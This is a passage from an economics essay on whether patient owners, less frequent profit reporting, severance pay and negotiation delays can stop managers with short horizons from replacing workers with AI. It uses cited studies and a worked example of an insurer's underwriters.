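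Fofanah didn't vary the twelve-period horizon, but under the same rule a shorter one can lead a firm to keep a person it would otherwise replace. With the wage set at 1, replacing a person saves 0.3 per period, or 3.6 over twelve periods, which exceeds the usual firing cost of 2. A firm that looked only six periods ahead would count a saving of 1.8 and keep the person. Firing costs make replacement an investment, with the expense first and the saving later, and short-sighted managers tend to avoid investments. The effect is weaker if the manager's bonus depends on adjusted earnings that leave out severance.

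### Family and foundation owners

A family that wants to pass a firm on to its children has reason to care about year 6. It can also make promises that a manager who will soon leave can't credibly make. If employees trust the family to keep them employed in bad times, they may accept lower pay.

Sraer and Thesmar (2007), in *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms*, studied companies on the French stock market from 1994 to 2000. About two-thirds were family firms, and they performed better than companies without a dominant owner, even when a descendant of the founder was in charge. Firms run by descendants paid lower wages but changed their staff numbers less when their industry had a good or bad year. Ellul, Pagano and Schivardi (2018), in *Employment and Wage Insurance within Firms*, found a similar trade-off across 41 countries, with family firms offering more secure jobs but less stable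 pay. Family firms offered more of this job security where state unemployment benefits were less generous, which suggests that employees value it and pay for it.

These family firms kept people through shocks that were mostly temporary. When orders will return in a year or two, keeping experienced staff saves the cost of hiring and training replacements. If AI permanently does the work better, keeping them adds cost without that saving. The evidence therefore suggests that family firms will be slower to dismiss people, but it doesn't show that they are better at judging which people they will need again.

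Family control also has drawbacks. Bennedsen and colleagues (2007), in *Inside the Family Firm*, compared Danish firms whose departing chief executive had a first-born son with those whose chief executive had a first-born daughter, because sons were more likely to take over. When a relative succeeded, operating profit as a share of assets fell by at least four percentage points. A mediocre heir is hard to remove, and may refuse a useful AI system because it is unfamiliar or buy a useless one on a friend's recommendation.

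Some companies, such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg in Denmark, are controlled by a foundation that can't sell them, or can do so only with difficulty. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish companies with such owners replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. A manager who expects to stay for ten years would consider the losses in years 3 to 6. But founders choose this structure for particular companies, so foundation ownership may not be the reason they last. Foundation-owned companies can also make large cuts. Novo Nordisk announced about 9,000 job cuts in September 2025 after losing ground to a competitor. And if such a company's managers are wrong about AI, an outside investor can't easily buy the company and correct them.

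### Quarterly and half-yearly reports

A more modest way to make listed companies patient is to have them report profits less often. The argument is that managers don't start projects that pay off slowly, because these look bad in the first few quarterly reports.

Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, studied US companies from 1950 to 1970, when regulators and stock exchanges made them move from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times. Companies that had to report more often cut their yearly investment in buildings and equipment by 1.5 to 1.9 percent of total assets, relative to companies whose schedule stayed the same. They had been investing about 9 percent, so the cut was roughly a fifth, and it lasted at least five years.

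Short-termism explains the investment cuts that followed more frequent reporting better than the possibility that the reports stopped managers from wasting money. Less waste should have raised productivity, but productivity and sales growth fell. The cuts also came mainly in industries where investment takes long to pay off, and companies didn't reduce inventories or cash.

Britain more recently tried a milder version of the same thing. From 2007, listed companies had to publish a statement between their half-yearly reports, and in 2014 the regulator dropped the requirement. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) found virtually no effect on investment in either direction. However, the statements didn't have to include profit figures, and by 2010 only 8 percent of companies gave both sales and earnings. So the British result doesn't contradict the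 American one as much as it seems to. The British case is more informative about the effects of dropping a reporting requirement. By October 2016, only 9 percent of the companies had gone back to reporting just half-yearly, and those that did tended to lose analyst coverage.

In May 2026, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting US companies choose to report half-yearly. This was still only a proposal in late November. Hintze's *Praised as a Reform but Opposed by Many* (2026) reports that Nasdaq's chief executive praised the idea as an antidote to short-termism. Investors mostly dislike it. In a survey of more than 2,500 members of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, about 70 percent opposed it. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presents a group of professors' view that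 the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harm.

Optional semiannual reporting may not affect earnings targets much. Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* notes that companies could still announce quarterly earnings voluntarily. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News* reports that, across 240,000 filings, share prices barely reacted to most quarterly reports unless the company released its earnings at the same time. A company that dropped the formal report but kept the announcement would still face the same target.

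Reporting every half-year instead of every quarter would also do little to discourage replacing people, because the insurer's losses begin in year 3 and even yearly reports would show two good years first. Less frequent reports could even make replacement look slightly better. When the insurer replaces its underwriters, it saves 7 million a year after AI fees and pays 4 million in severance at the start. The first quarterly report would show a loss of 2.25 million from the decision, but the first half-yearly report would show a loss of only 0.5 million. The redesign of claims handling gains nothing comparable, because it costs money for two full years under either schedule.

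### Stopping a bad replacement without stopping a good one

Each of these institutions improves the decision only if it separates bad replacements from good ones. The table compares the insurer's original case, in which losses follow two years of savings, with a replacement that saves 10 million in each of the six years. It shows what each is worth to the manager who decides, in millions, at a discount rate of 10 percent.

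| | Replacement that goes wrong | Replacement that keeps working | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year horizon | +17.4 | +17.4 | Both |
| The same, with severance of 10 million | +7.4 | +7.4 | Both |
| The same, with a year of negotiations | +8.3 | +8.3 | Both, a year later |
| The same, with severance and negotiations | −0.8 | −0.8 | Neither |
| Six-year horizon | −3.6 | +43.6 | Only the good one |

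The two replacements look identical to a manager who counts only two years, so any cost or delay that stops one also stops the other. A year's delay weakens the temptation considerably, because a manager who leaves after year 2 then collects only one year of savings. But the delay costs the owners about 9 million if the AI would have worked from the start. Protection can therefore slow the adoption of good technology even while it prevents some bad decisions.

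If short-termism is the cause, patient owners are the most promising of these institutions, because only a longer horizon changes the choice in the right direction. But the manager has to adopt the owners' horizon too. If a family with a six-year horizon pays its chief executive a yearly bonus, the chief executive still has a two-year horizon. The buyback study found no loss of productivity at companies with more long-term institutional investors, so owners seem able to lengthen a manager's horizon without controlling the firm.

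Patient owners don't help if the manager expects the bad replacement to keep working. Delay helps more in this case, because a year of negotiations that includes a proper trial could show that the AI overpays claims before any employees leave. Employees on the board or in the works council might know this even sooner. Shareholders might not believe them, though, since the same employees would probably also object to the good replacement.

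Patience doesn't help in the layoff trap either, but severance pay does somewhat better there. It charges the firm for each dismissal, much like the tax on automated jobs, and gives the money to the people who lose their income. The firm can avoid paying it by not filling jobs when people leave, so it protects only current employees.
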